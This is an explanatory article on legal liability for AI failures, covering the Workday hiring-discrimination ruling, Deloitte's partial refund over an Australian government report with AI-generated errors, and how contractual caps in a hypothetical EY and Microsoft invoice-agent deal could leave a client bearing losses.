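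In hiring, a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination will usually bring a claim against the employer. The employer can't avoid liability by blaming the software, and it will have its own duties under the EU's AI Act. But in 2024, a US federal judge let an applicant's case proceed against a supplier, the HR software company Workday, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated, but it suggests that a company that builds a CV-ranking system could be sued alongside its client.

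Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee for an Australian government report that contained AI errors. It wrote the report, on the system that enforces welfare rules, for the employment department in 2025, for a fee of about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found that the report cited works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's corrected version disclosed the use of an OpenAI model on Azure. The department said the report's recommendations still stood.

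The consulting firm gave a refund even though the AI model came from another company, but the refund covered only part of its fee. An outsider found the errors after the Australian department had published the report. They were fairly easy to correct because they were in one public document. An agent that repeats a mistake in thousands of payments could cost a client far more than the project did.

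A partial refund would then cover little of the loss, and contracts often limit what a client can claim. Suppose an invoice agent that EY charged $600,000 to build causes a loss of $1 million. EY has limited its liability to that fee, and Microsoft has limited its liability to a year's usage charges, or $60,000 for 10,000 tasks a month at 50 cents each. Even if both pay up to their limits, the client loses $340,000.

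A client's claim may stall if EY blames the model and Microsoft blames the way EY set it up. The companies promise "accountability across both organizations" but don't say which of them pays. The client can ask one company to take responsibility for the whole system and settle any dispute with the other itself. If EY accepts, the client should also check which EY firm is bound. Although the SEC treats EY's network as one firm when judging independence, a client can usually claim only against the member firm that signed its contract.
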